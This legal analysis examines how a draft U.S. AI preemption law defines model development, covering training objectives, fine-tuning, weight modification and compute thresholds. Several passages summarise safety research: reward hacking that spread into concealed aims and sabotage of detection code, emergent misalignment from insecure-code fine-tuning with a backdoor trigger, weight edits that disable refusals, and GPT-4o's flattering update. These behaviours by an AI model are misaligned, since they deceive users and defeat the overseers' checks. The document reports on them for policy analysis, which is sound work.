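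Scheduled retraining is harder to classify. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud-detection model every night on the day's transactions and puts the new version into service each morning. The bank can test the new weights and reject them, so its work resembles the July 26 update on a faster schedule. If every new set of weights begins a new period before deployment, the bank develops a model every night and deploys it every morning. A state could then regulate how the bank uses the model but not how the bank retrains it.

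A practical dividing line would be whether the developer can withhold the new weights before anyone relies on them. To adopt it, Congress could add *changes that a deployed model makes to its own weights in operation* to the post-deployment clause. This wording would leave the keyboard's adjustments to the states and would not cover the bank's nightly retraining. A sponsor who wanted preemption to cover both could define development to include *training at any time*, but that would remove the time limit for training.

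## Setting training and fine-tuning objectives

The first act in the definition is determining "training or fine-tuning objectives", but GAAIA does not define "objective". The word could mean a formula used in training, a document setting out the model's rules of conduct, or a business goal such as winning customers in schools. A state law can regulate one of these and not the others, so the meaning of "objective" affects which laws section 121 would block.

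### Loss and reward

In engineering, an objective is a quantity that the training software calculates and then tries to lower or raise. A quantity to be lowered is a loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the loss on a passage of text is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. For each token in the passage, *p* is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of about 2.30. More than half of the loss comes from the second token, which had the lowest probability. If training raises that token's probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61.

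The formula has no term for truth, safety or usefulness, so a false sentence that the model predicts well produces a lower loss than a true sentence that it predicts badly. Developers of language models mostly use this formula or something close to it, and their models differ for other reasons, including the text they train on.

After pretraining, developers have more to decide. A common objective at this stage, which training tries to raise, is

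*J* = E[*r*] − *β* × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here E[*r*] is the average reward for the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage began. The number *β* sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, training may push the model toward strange text that happens to score well.

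Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the reference model gives them equally often, *β* is 1, and the rewards are 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Multiplying each answer's starting share by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the mix of answers with the highest *J*. The first answer gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A model that always gave the first answer would earn a higher average reward, 2 instead of 1.73, but the divergence would rise from 0.11 to 0.69, and *J* would drop from 1.62 to 1.31.

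Now suppose the developer decides that the first answer is flattery and subtracts a penalty of 2 from its reward. The reward falls to 0 and the answer's share falls to 27%, so changing one number reverses which answer the model usually gives. The shares also depend on *β*, which sets how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. With the original rewards and *β* at 0.25, the first answer's share would be 98%.

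A real model is trained on many such rewards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes using reinforcement learning (training on rewards) to train a single model across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once. For each domain, someone has to decide how to score answers and how much the domain counts. A statute that refers to "determining" objectives may therefore cover hundreds of decisions by different teams, some as small as the penalty in the example.

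### Three readings of "objectives"

Lawyers could take "objective" to mean the mathematical target, the written target for the model's behavior, or the business purpose behind the model. Each reading is wider than the one before. The table applies them to a company training a model for a homework tutor.

| The company's decision | Mathematical target | Written behavioral target | Business purpose |
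|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that lead a student to solve the next problem alone | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Adopt a written rule that the model should not produce finished essays | Outside, unless the rule feeds into a reward | Inside | Inside |
| Build a tutor that school districts will buy | Outside | Outside | Inside |

A decision that falls outside "objectives" can still count as development, because the definition's list is illustrative. But the company would then have to rely on the definition's general words, and a state would have more room to argue that the decision isn't development.

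Case law gives the mathematical reading good support. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that night work and day work did not involve different "working conditions" under the Equal Pay Act, though in ordinary speech they might. Congress had borrowed the phrase from specialists in job evaluation, who used it for physical surroundings and hazards, so the Court adopted their meaning. "Training or fine-tuning objectives" is likewise an engineer's phrase, and the words beside it in the definition, "weights or other parameters", are also technical.

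An earlier draft bill, Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, supports the same reading. It defines a developer partly as someone who "determines training or fine-tuning objectives", which is very close to GAAIA's language. It separately defines a "model behavior specification" as a document setting out a system's intended behaviors and constraints, and requires that document to explain how its directives guide training. Ball would hardly have needed the second term if "objectives" already included the written rules. A court would give a private draft little weight, but the draft suggests how people who write such bills use these words.

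The mathematical reading can exclude the decisions that matter most. If "objective" means only the formula, most companies that fine-tune a model have not determined one. Suppose a shop uploads its old customer conversations to a fine-tuning service, which applies a standard loss formula that the shop has never seen. The shop has chosen what the model should learn, but not the formula. Yet under GAAIA, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the result, and a developer is someone who sets objectives. These provisions are easier to reconcile if setting an objective includes deciding what the model should learn to do.

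OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known written target. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls it a "public description of how we want our models to behave". The revision organizes it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One rule, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), is that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The penalty for flattery in the two-answer example is one way to express such a rule numerically.

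OpenAI's vocabulary has changed over time. In May 2024 it released a first draft of its Model Spec, which its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described as specifying how the company wanted its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a part of that draft headed "Objectives", which consisted of broad principles: assist the developer and the user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. So a leading developer has used "objective" for a written behavioral target, which weakens any claim that the word has only a mathematical meaning in the industry.

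The written rule and the formula are sometimes hard to separate. A developer can give its rules to a second model, have that model grade answers for compliance, and use the grades as rewards. The rule against flattery is then an input to the reward calculation, so rewriting it changes the reward. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company is training its models to align to the document's principles. But a specification can also contain rules that a company enforces without training. Constantin reports that the October revision covers the use of past chats and memories, and that users and developers can change most of the rules. A company could carry out much of that through standing instructions.

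The business-purpose reading has the least support. The draft refers to *training or fine-tuning* objectives, and companies have many aims that they never train a model to pursue. The 2025 Model Spec lists keeping OpenAI's "license to operate" as something the company needs to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Counting purposes as objectives would also make it less clear who is a developer, since a hospital that orders a custom model has a purpose for it even if the hospital knows nothing about rewards.

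GAAIA attaches the word "objective" to training and makes "determining" it the relevant act. A developer cannot determine an objective that is only implicit in how a model turns out. Supporters of broad preemption could answer that other AI statutes use "objective" loosely. The federal definition of artificial intelligence, which the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, reproduces in a glossary, refers to systems that work toward "human-defined objectives". Colorado's original AI law, quoted in slides for a Colorado General Assembly task force, covered systems with "any explicit or implicit objective". In both, though, "objective" means what a system is for while it operates.

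The widest reading would seldom change the result. A state that forbids companies to train a model for a certain purpose is restricting training, which the definition names separately. (Texas already has prohibitions that depend on a developer's intent.) The reading matters more for a law that regulates only the decision about purpose, such as a duty to file a statement of intended use before training starts. Filing that statement is part of setting objectives under the business-purpose reading, but under the other two a state could argue that it has asked about a product plan.

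The most sensible reading covers formulas, rewards and any written rules a developer uses in training. Congress could adopt it by defining training or fine-tuning objectives as *the loss or reward functions used in training, and any specification of intended behavior used to select training data or assign rewards*. This definition would protect the company's decision about how the tutor should treat requests for essays, if the company trains the model to follow that decision. It would not cover the decision to sell to schools.

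### Choosing the data instead of the objective

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, changed what its model Kimi K3.1 Pro could do by changing the training material. The company planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not push the limits of freely available models.

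Moonshot compared three models on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, the earlier model that Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 that the version without cuts had shown.

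A developer can remove passages or exercises from training without changing a formula or announcing a new objective. Most engineers would say that the versions before and after the cut have the same objective and different data. But there is a mathematical case that the objectives differ. The pretraining loss is a sum over the text the developer selected, so deleting a passage deletes its terms from the sum. In reinforcement learning, dropping a hacking exercise removes its rewards from the average. On this view, an objective includes both the formula and the text or exercises it is applied to.

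The other readings depend on why Moonshot made the cuts. If the company wrote down that the open model should be worse at attacking software, that was a behavioral target, and the filtering was a means of reaching it. Limiting misuse might also count as a business purpose. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, treats measurement and reduction as parts of one effort, in which Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowered it before releasing the weights.

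Whether filtering training data counts as setting an objective makes little difference for preemption, because choosing training data is development either way. A state law requiring developers to remove cyberattack material would likely be preempted under any reading. The classification matters more to a state that tries to draft its law to avoid preemption. A state that orders a certain mix of training data without regulating the reward is still telling the developer what to teach the model.

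Kimi also illustrates the limits of a law about objectives, since a company can make a model better at something without trying to. Suppose a state forbade developers to train a model with the objective of breaking into computers. Moonshot could cite the cuts as evidence that it had done the opposite. Yet the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, probably because much programming skill carries over to exploiting software flaws.

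### Why the result can differ from the objective

Training changes weights according to scores on the examples it uses, and many different behaviors can get the same scores. The reward is also a substitute for what the developer wants. A developer who wants correct software may reward software that passes a set of tests, because a computer can check the tests in seconds. Suppose passing receives a reward of 2, and an honest solution passes half the time while a trick passes every time. The honest solution then averages a reward of 1 and the trick averages 2. If the model starts out equally likely to produce either one and *β* is 1, training toward the best mix gives the trick a 73% share, as in the two-answer example.

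Changing the reward does not always improve the result. In an internal test that Moonshot describes, Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on a controller for a simulated human body. The body went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds, but adjusting the reward did not improve its arm movements, and the model had to investigate how the simulator behaved.

Adding one reward can also weaken the effect of another. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users found it excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's written rules already prohibited its models from flattering people, so the company had determined an objective that opposed flattery under the behavioral reading but one that favored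 it under the mathematical reading.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) deliberately created a more serious gap. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, in one version of the experiment by training it on documents that described the cheats. Then they trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training program, choosing tasks they knew were open to these cheats, and rewarded it for passing the tests. One cheat made a program stop early and report success before the tests could fail.

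The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. As it did so, its behavior also got worse in situations unrelated to passing tests, in ways the reward had never favored. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while concealing other aims. When they had it work as a coding agent on a project for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts.

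In another version, the researchers kept the tests and the reward for passing them the same but added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. Because the researchers picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheats, these percentages don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. The comparison shows that a regulator could know the exact reward and still be unable to predict how the model would behave.

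### Rules about choices and rules about results

A law on objectives governs a choice that the developer makes, while a law on behavior governs a result that the developer may or may not achieve. A state could address the same concern in either way:

| Concern | Law on the objective | Law on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Developers may not reward a model for high user ratings | A chatbot may not praise a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine |
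| Hacking | Developers may not reward a model for breaking into computers | A service may not give users working attacks on hospital networks |
| Lending | Training must penalize differences in approval rates between groups | A lender's approval rates may not differ between groups by more than a set amount |

The laws in the middle column dictate an objective even on the narrowest reading, so section 121 would very probably block them. Those in the right-hand column regulate products in use, and the post-deployment clause gives a state a good argument for each. Companies can comply with these laws without retraining a model, which answers Bullock's objection. For example, a lender may be able to change its cutoff score, and a chatbot operator can filter conversations about medicine.

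Laws on training objectives are easier to obey and to check than laws on behavior, because a company knows which rewards it used and an inspector can read the code. But a law against training a model to sabotage software would not have covered Anthropic's experiment, in which the model sabotaged software although the researchers rewarded only passing tests. A law on behavior would apply to the sabotage whatever had caused it, but developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and is testing new training methods. A law on behavior could therefore require reasonable care, or allow developers time to fix problems before penalties begin.

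Careless drafting can leave it unclear whether a law regulates a developer's objective or the outcome of training. A ban on "training a model to deceive users" could apply only to a developer that wanted deception, or to any developer whose training produced it. The second reading depends on the outcome but still names training as the forbidden act, so it would be at least as exposed to preemption as the first. A state that cares about the outcome would do better to forbid *offering a service that deceives users*, without mentioning how the deception arose.

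Reports about Kimi show how easily a training choice can be confused with its result. Moonshot removed training material, and Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported that the company had as a result reduced the model's "cyber-offensive capabilities". A state that required developers to remove such material would be prescribing training data, while one that required them to reduce those capabilities before release would be setting a capability threshold, which the definition expressly covers.

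States could also act on training objectives by holding companies to what they tell the public about them. OpenAI says its Model Spec includes public commitments about "training intent" as well as behavior. If a company announced that it did not train its chatbot to maximize the time people spend on it, but its training reward did exactly that, a state could sue under an ordinary consumer-fraud statute, which section 121 leaves in force. The state would be enforcing a duty to tell customers the truth, whatever objective the company had chosen.

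## Training, fine-tuning and substantially modifying weights

The definition next covers "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise substantially modifying the weights or other parameters" of a model. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* rests its reply to Bullock on the word "model". For anyone who adapts an existing model, "substantially" looks just as important. If it limits only "modifying", every fine-tune counts as development, however small, but if it also limits training and fine-tuning, small jobs do not count.

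### Which words "substantially" limits

The first reading is more natural grammatically, because an adverb just before "modifying" does not normally apply to earlier items in a list. Courts sometimes decline to apply a limit to earlier items even when it comes at the end of the list. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), a statute lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for any of three kinds of sexual offense, and the list ended with the words "involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier victim was an adult. The Supreme Court held that those words limited only the last offense, so he got the longer sentence.

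The best argument for the second reading is the word "otherwise", which implies that training and fine-tuning are themselves ways of substantially modifying weights. The statute in *Paroline v. United States* (2014) required offenders to pay for listed losses, such as a victim's medical costs and lost income, and for any other losses that were a "proximate result" of the crime. The Court applied that causal limit to every loss on the list because the catch-all described what the listed losses had in common.

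GAAIA's definition of a developer favors the first reading because it makes whoever fine-tunes an existing model the developer of the result, regardless of how much the model changed. ARI's looser description of a developer as someone who "designs, trains, or substantially modifies" a model could leave out a person who makes only a small fine-tune.

A hobbyist who downloads a published model and fine-tunes it at home on 300 family recipes has, on the better reading, developed a model. Section 121 protects the hobbyist as a developer without imposing any duties. A state could not require the hobbyist to register before fine-tuning, but it could regulate what the hobbyist later offers to the public. The other reading would probably have the same result. This fine-tuning would not be a listed act, but the definition's general words would still cover it as something a developer does to a model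 before deployment.

"Substantially" therefore matters mainly for changes that are neither training nor fine-tuning, and even there it has little effect. To count as a developer, a person must also set training or fine-tuning objectives. Someone who only compresses a published model sets none, so on a strict reading that person is not a developer and the compression is not development, however drastic it is. A laboratory that compresses its own model before release is already a developer, and the general words probably cover the compression even if the change is minor.

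### How each technique changes a model

In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model and allows every weight to change. A single weight might go from 0.8000 to 0.7996, and the new behavior comes from the combined effect of billions of such changes. This takes a lot of memory because the training software must store several numbers for each weight it may adjust.

A low-rank adapter is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. If *W* is one of these grids, the adapter consists of two thin grids, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with

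*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Developers usually also multiply *BA* by a fixed scaling number, which does not affect the count. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-8 adapter for that grid, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so the adapter adds 65,536, or 0.39% of the original count.

Multiplying *B* by *A* produces a grid the same size as *W*, in which each entry is the sum of eight products. Adding that grid to *W* can change all 16.8 million weights. The developer may keep the adapter as a separate file and apply it whenever the model runs, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer may also add it to the original weights permanently, which changes nearly all of them. The model gives essentially the same answers either way.

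Training an adapter should count as modifying a model's weights, even if the company keeps the adapter separate. Engineers call this fine-tuning, which the definition names. GAAIA also defines a model as the values that determine its function, and those values include the adapter's numbers.

Other techniques change weights without training. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, the software rounds almost every weight. Pruning removes weights, often those closest to zero, on the theory that they contribute least. Merging combines two models of the same design. The simplest version averages their weights, so a weight of 0.6 in one model and 0.2 in the other becomes 0.4. Developers often train a model further after pruning or quantization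 to recover lost accuracy, and that step does count as training.

In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The large model's weights don't change, so the developer hasn't modified it, but has trained a new model that may be able to do much of what the large one can.

| Technique | Effect on weights | A listed act under section 121? |
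|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Shifts nearly all of them slightly | Yes, as fine-tuning |
| Low-rank adapter | Adds a small set, which the developer may fold into the originals | Yes, as fine-tuning |
| Quantization | Rounds nearly all of them | Only if substantial |
| Pruning | Removes some | Only if substantial |
| Merging | Combines those of two or more models | Only if substantial |
| Distillation | Creates a new set in another model | Yes, as training the new model |
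| New instructions, retrieval or output filter | None | No |

The last row lists some of the most common ways to change a chatbot, including retrieval, a search step that finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the user's question. A law firm can use retrieval to give its chatbot last week's court rulings and take them out tomorrow. If the firm fine-tuned the model on the rulings, it would alter the weights and could not cleanly remove one ruling later. Retrieval may change the chatbot's answers far more than a light fine-tune would, but it does not modify weights, so the word "substantially" cannot bring it within the clause.

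### Measuring a change by computing power

A court deciding whether a change to the weights was substantial would need a way to measure it. The share of weights changed is a poor measure. The same adapter can count as changing 0.39% of the weights or nearly 100%, depending on how the developer stores it, and rounding the weights changes close to 100% of them even when the model's answers barely change.

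Computing power is easier to use because developers already track it. The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power to help determine when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The modification must lead to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

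Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An insurance company then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of claims correspondence. This takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 1/150,000 of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the number of training tokens matters. The company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

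The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. A fixed amount would have covered routine work on large models and excluded major changes to small ones.

A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models that pose systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, for other general-purpose models. In the example, a modifier who couldn't estimate the laboratory's compute would face a threshold about 63 times lower than one who could, but the claims fine-tune would still fall far below that lower threshold.

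A company whose modification meets the test has to document only that modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company also takes on the risk-assessment duties. The Commission conceded that few modifications currently meet the test, which it called primarily forward-looking.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The one-third figure appears unchanged as of early December 2026. The European Commission's AI Office has also published answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the answers cover how responsibility may shift when another company modifies or fine-tunes a model.

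The same fraction would have a different effect in section 121. In Europe, modifiers who exceed the threshold take on duties, so a high threshold spares small modifiers. Section 121, however, protects development from state law. If a fine-tune had to use a third of the original compute to count as development, states could regulate almost every fine-tune in the country, including those made by hobbyists.

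### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

The Commission's test assumes that a large change in a model takes a lot of computing. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence against this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for coding help, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that it did not mention.

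The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some answers it called for AI to enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

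A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. A model fine-tuned on the same kind of insecure code also did not become misaligned when the users in the examples explicitly asked for such code, for instance to teach a computer security class. The broad change seems to have come from examples in which the assistant harmed an unsuspecting user, and not merely from the flaws in the code.

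The effect was weaker in the open models that the team tested. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned with a rank-32 adapter, gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5% of the time. Even if the 6,000 examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about a millionth of the 5.5 trillion tokens that Qwen's developer reported for the model's additional training on code. The fine-tuning would therefore fall far below the threshold in the one-third test.

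Later work produced a stronger effect with a smaller change. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of some models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. The team also produced it in a model with 14 billion weights by adding a single rank-1 adapter, which contains about 19,000 numbers, to one matrix.

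Small fine-tunes can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behavior.

These experiments do not show that the recipe model is dangerous, because the researchers chose harmful training data and the rates depended heavily on the model and the questions. But a regulator can't assume that a small fine-tune will have small effects. Editing weights directly, without training, can also change a model's behavior substantially. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern inside open chat models that accompanied their refusals of harmful requests. They edited the weights so that the models could no longer produce this pattern, which largely disabled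 refusal and left other abilities mostly intact.

| Change | Share of weights changed | Over a third of original compute? | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter trained on insecure code | A few percent or less if separate, nearly all if merged | No | Broad in some models |
| Direct edit that disables refusals | Many | No | Large for harmful requests |
| Rounding to 4 bits | Nearly all | No | Usually slight |
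| Further training on half as many tokens as the original run | Nearly all | Yes | Usually large |

### Measuring a change by its effects

The table suggests that a statute should measure a modification by its effect on the model's capability or risk. This measure is the closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is hard to apply. The insecure-code model had become more likely to behave badly but no more capable, so a test of its abilities would have missed the change. In another version of the experiment, Betley's team included the flawed code only where the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model rarely misbehaved unless the phrase was present, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

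Measuring a modification by its effect is especially awkward in a preemption clause. A company that is unsure of its own safety duties can run the tests anyway, but a legislature has to know what it may regulate before it passes a law. Suppose a state requires a safety test after every modification that removes refusals by editing weights directly. If preemption depended on each edit's effect, section 121 might block the law for one laboratory and not for another, and neither could know whether the law applied to it until it had made the edit and tested the result.

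The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. product-liability bill from Senators Dick Durbin of Illinois and Josh Hawley of Missouri, defines substantial modification by a different kind of effect. It covers a deployer's deliberate change to a product's purpose, use, function or design that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. A change that only reduces risk does not count. A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes liable as if it were the developer, and the original developer is not strictly liable for harm that the modification alone caused.

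This test suits a lawsuit, in which a court looks back at one product and decides who should pay, but it would be a bad fit for section 121. It applies to whole AI systems, so a deployer could meet it without changing any weights. For example, if a clothing shop instructed its sales chatbot to diagnose skin conditions, that could be a substantial modification. The test also depends on what someone else expected, so it can miss a dangerous fine-tune. A laboratory that sells a fine-tuning service has authorized its customers to fine-tune, and a customer whose model went wrong might argue that the laboratory should have anticipated it.

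Congress could instead leave the measure to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue criteria for deciding whether a change to a frontier model is a substantial modification. Each large developer would also have to explain in its frontier AI framework how it makes that decision. A regulator can combine measures. It might exempt ordinary rounding, require tests after any edit that affects refusals, and presume that a change is substantial if it uses more than a certain amount of computing. It can also revise the rule when a new technique appears.

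GAAIA's section 121 doesn't assign anyone to define "substantially", so judges would have to decide what it means case by case. The section would also expire after three years, perhaps before an appeals court had ruled. A regulator's criteria would help only if the statute directed the regulator to the right kind of change, and the FRONTIER Act has a problem on this point.

### Adding up computing power

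The FRONTIER Act also uses computing power to decide which models it covers. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then spends 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> crosses the threshold, although neither stage would alone. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the law by dividing training into several shorter runs. GAAIA counts fine-tuning in much the same way.

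The count is less clear when two companies do the training. Suppose one laboratory publishes the weights of the model that took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and another company downloads them and does the further 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training. The definition of a frontier model refers to "the original training run" but doesn't require the same developer to have carried it out. On that wording, the second company's model is a frontier model, because the combined total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

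Whether the second company is a "frontier developer" is a separate question. The bill defines one as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. The company can argue that these words refer to its own computing, which was only a fifth of the threshold. They would be redundant if they referred to the model's total, because a frontier model by definition has a total above 10<sup>26</sup>. The government could answer that they refer to the definition of a frontier model, which adds the stages together.

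California's SB 53 is clearer because it refers to the amount of computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The FRONTIER Act copies much of the surrounding language but omits those words. A court might read the omission as a deliberate change or as careless editing.

Whether the original model's compute counts toward a fine-tuned model matters most to people with very little computing power. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a published model on recipes, and the original took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If those operations count, the recipe model is a frontier model and the hobbyist is a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum revenue for that status, so the hobbyist would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the model and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. GAAIA avoids this result because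 it sets a revenue threshold for all frontier developers, not only large ones.

A court would probably read the FRONTIER Act to count only the developer's own computing, if only to exempt the hobbyist. But that reading would also exempt a wealthy company that bought a model just below the threshold and trained it well past that point. The European approach falls between the two, since a modifier inherits the systemic-risk classification only if its own work passes the one-third mark. Congress could similarly provide that *a developer counts another entity's computing power only if its own further training exceeds a stated share of the total*. That share would need to be below about 18% to cover the company that added 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because those operations made up about 18% of the total.

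### One phrase with two meanings

In the passage on computing power, "substantial modification" has to mean further training, since it follows fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a sentence about counting operations. But the FRONTIER Act defines the phrase as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature.

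The computing rule makes no sense if the definition of "substantial modification" is substituted into it. The developer would have to count the operations it used for fine-tuning, for reinforcement learning and for *other significant changes in how the model is deployed*, but a deployment change such as publishing the weights uses no training compute. The definitions are also circular, because the rule uses "substantial modification" to decide whether a model is a frontier model, while a substantial modification is defined as a change to a frontier model.

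A developer could try to exploit the mistake. Suppose the laboratory with the 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> model resumes pretraining on new text, using another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and doesn't change how it deploys the model. It argues that resumed pretraining is not fine-tuning, because its aim is as broad as before, and is not reinforcement learning either. It concludes that the extra operations don't count and the model stays below the threshold.

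Courts can avoid such results by departing from a statute's definition. In *Lawson v. Suwannee Fruit & Steamship Co.* (1949), a worker who was already blind in one eye from a cause unrelated to work lost the sight of the other on the job. The statute limited an employer's liability where a worker had a "previous disability", but it defined "disability" as an incapacity resulting from a work injury. The Supreme Court declined to apply the definition mechanically, because doing so would have made the language incongruous and defeated one of the law's main purposes. The FRONTIER Act's computing rule is a good candidate for the same treatment.

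The mistake probably came from adapting state law. The computing rule in California's SB 53 refers to "other material modifications" without defining the phrase. The FRONTIER Act replaced "material" with "substantial", a word it had already used for something else. Restoring "material" would cause a new conflict, because the bill defines "material modification" as a significant change to a developer's safety framework. A better fix would be to count *fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any other further training*.

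The bill shows another sign of hasty editing where it tells the Under Secretary to write criteria. It refers there to substantial modification "within the meaning of subsection (t) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (t). The definition is in paragraph 20, and *t* is the twentieth letter of the alphabet, so the intended reference is easy to work out.

The deployment meaning has a more serious effect on transparency reports, which a developer must publish when it deploys a frontier model that is new or includes a substantial modification. If a laboratory fine-tunes its chatbot's model and swaps in the new weights behind the same interface, it has not obviously changed how it deploys the model. Unless the updated model counts as new, the laboratory may not have to publish a report, even if the fine-tuning had effects like those in the insecure-code experiment.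 The Under Secretary could not fully close this gap, because the criteria must stay within the statutory definition. Congress could close it by adding *or in the model's weights* after "deployed", while keeping the condition that the change makes a new risk assessment necessary.

GAAIA has a milder version of the problem. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists "substantial modification" among the terms that section 101 defines, and section 121 uses the phrase "substantially modifying the weights". A company might argue that the two phrases should mean the same thing, but section 121 refers to modifying weights or other parameters and covers only acts before deployment. A definition aimed at changes in how a developer releases a model would therefore make little sense there.

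### A list of techniques, and models trained on other models

The FRONTIER Act is far more precise about altered weights in its section on emergency orders. By default, an order also covers versions of the named model with modified weights, and the bill lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, pruning, or merging with another model" as examples of modification. The rule does not use the word "substantial", so a developer could not avoid an order by arguing that its adapter contained only 0.39% as many numbers as the original matrix.

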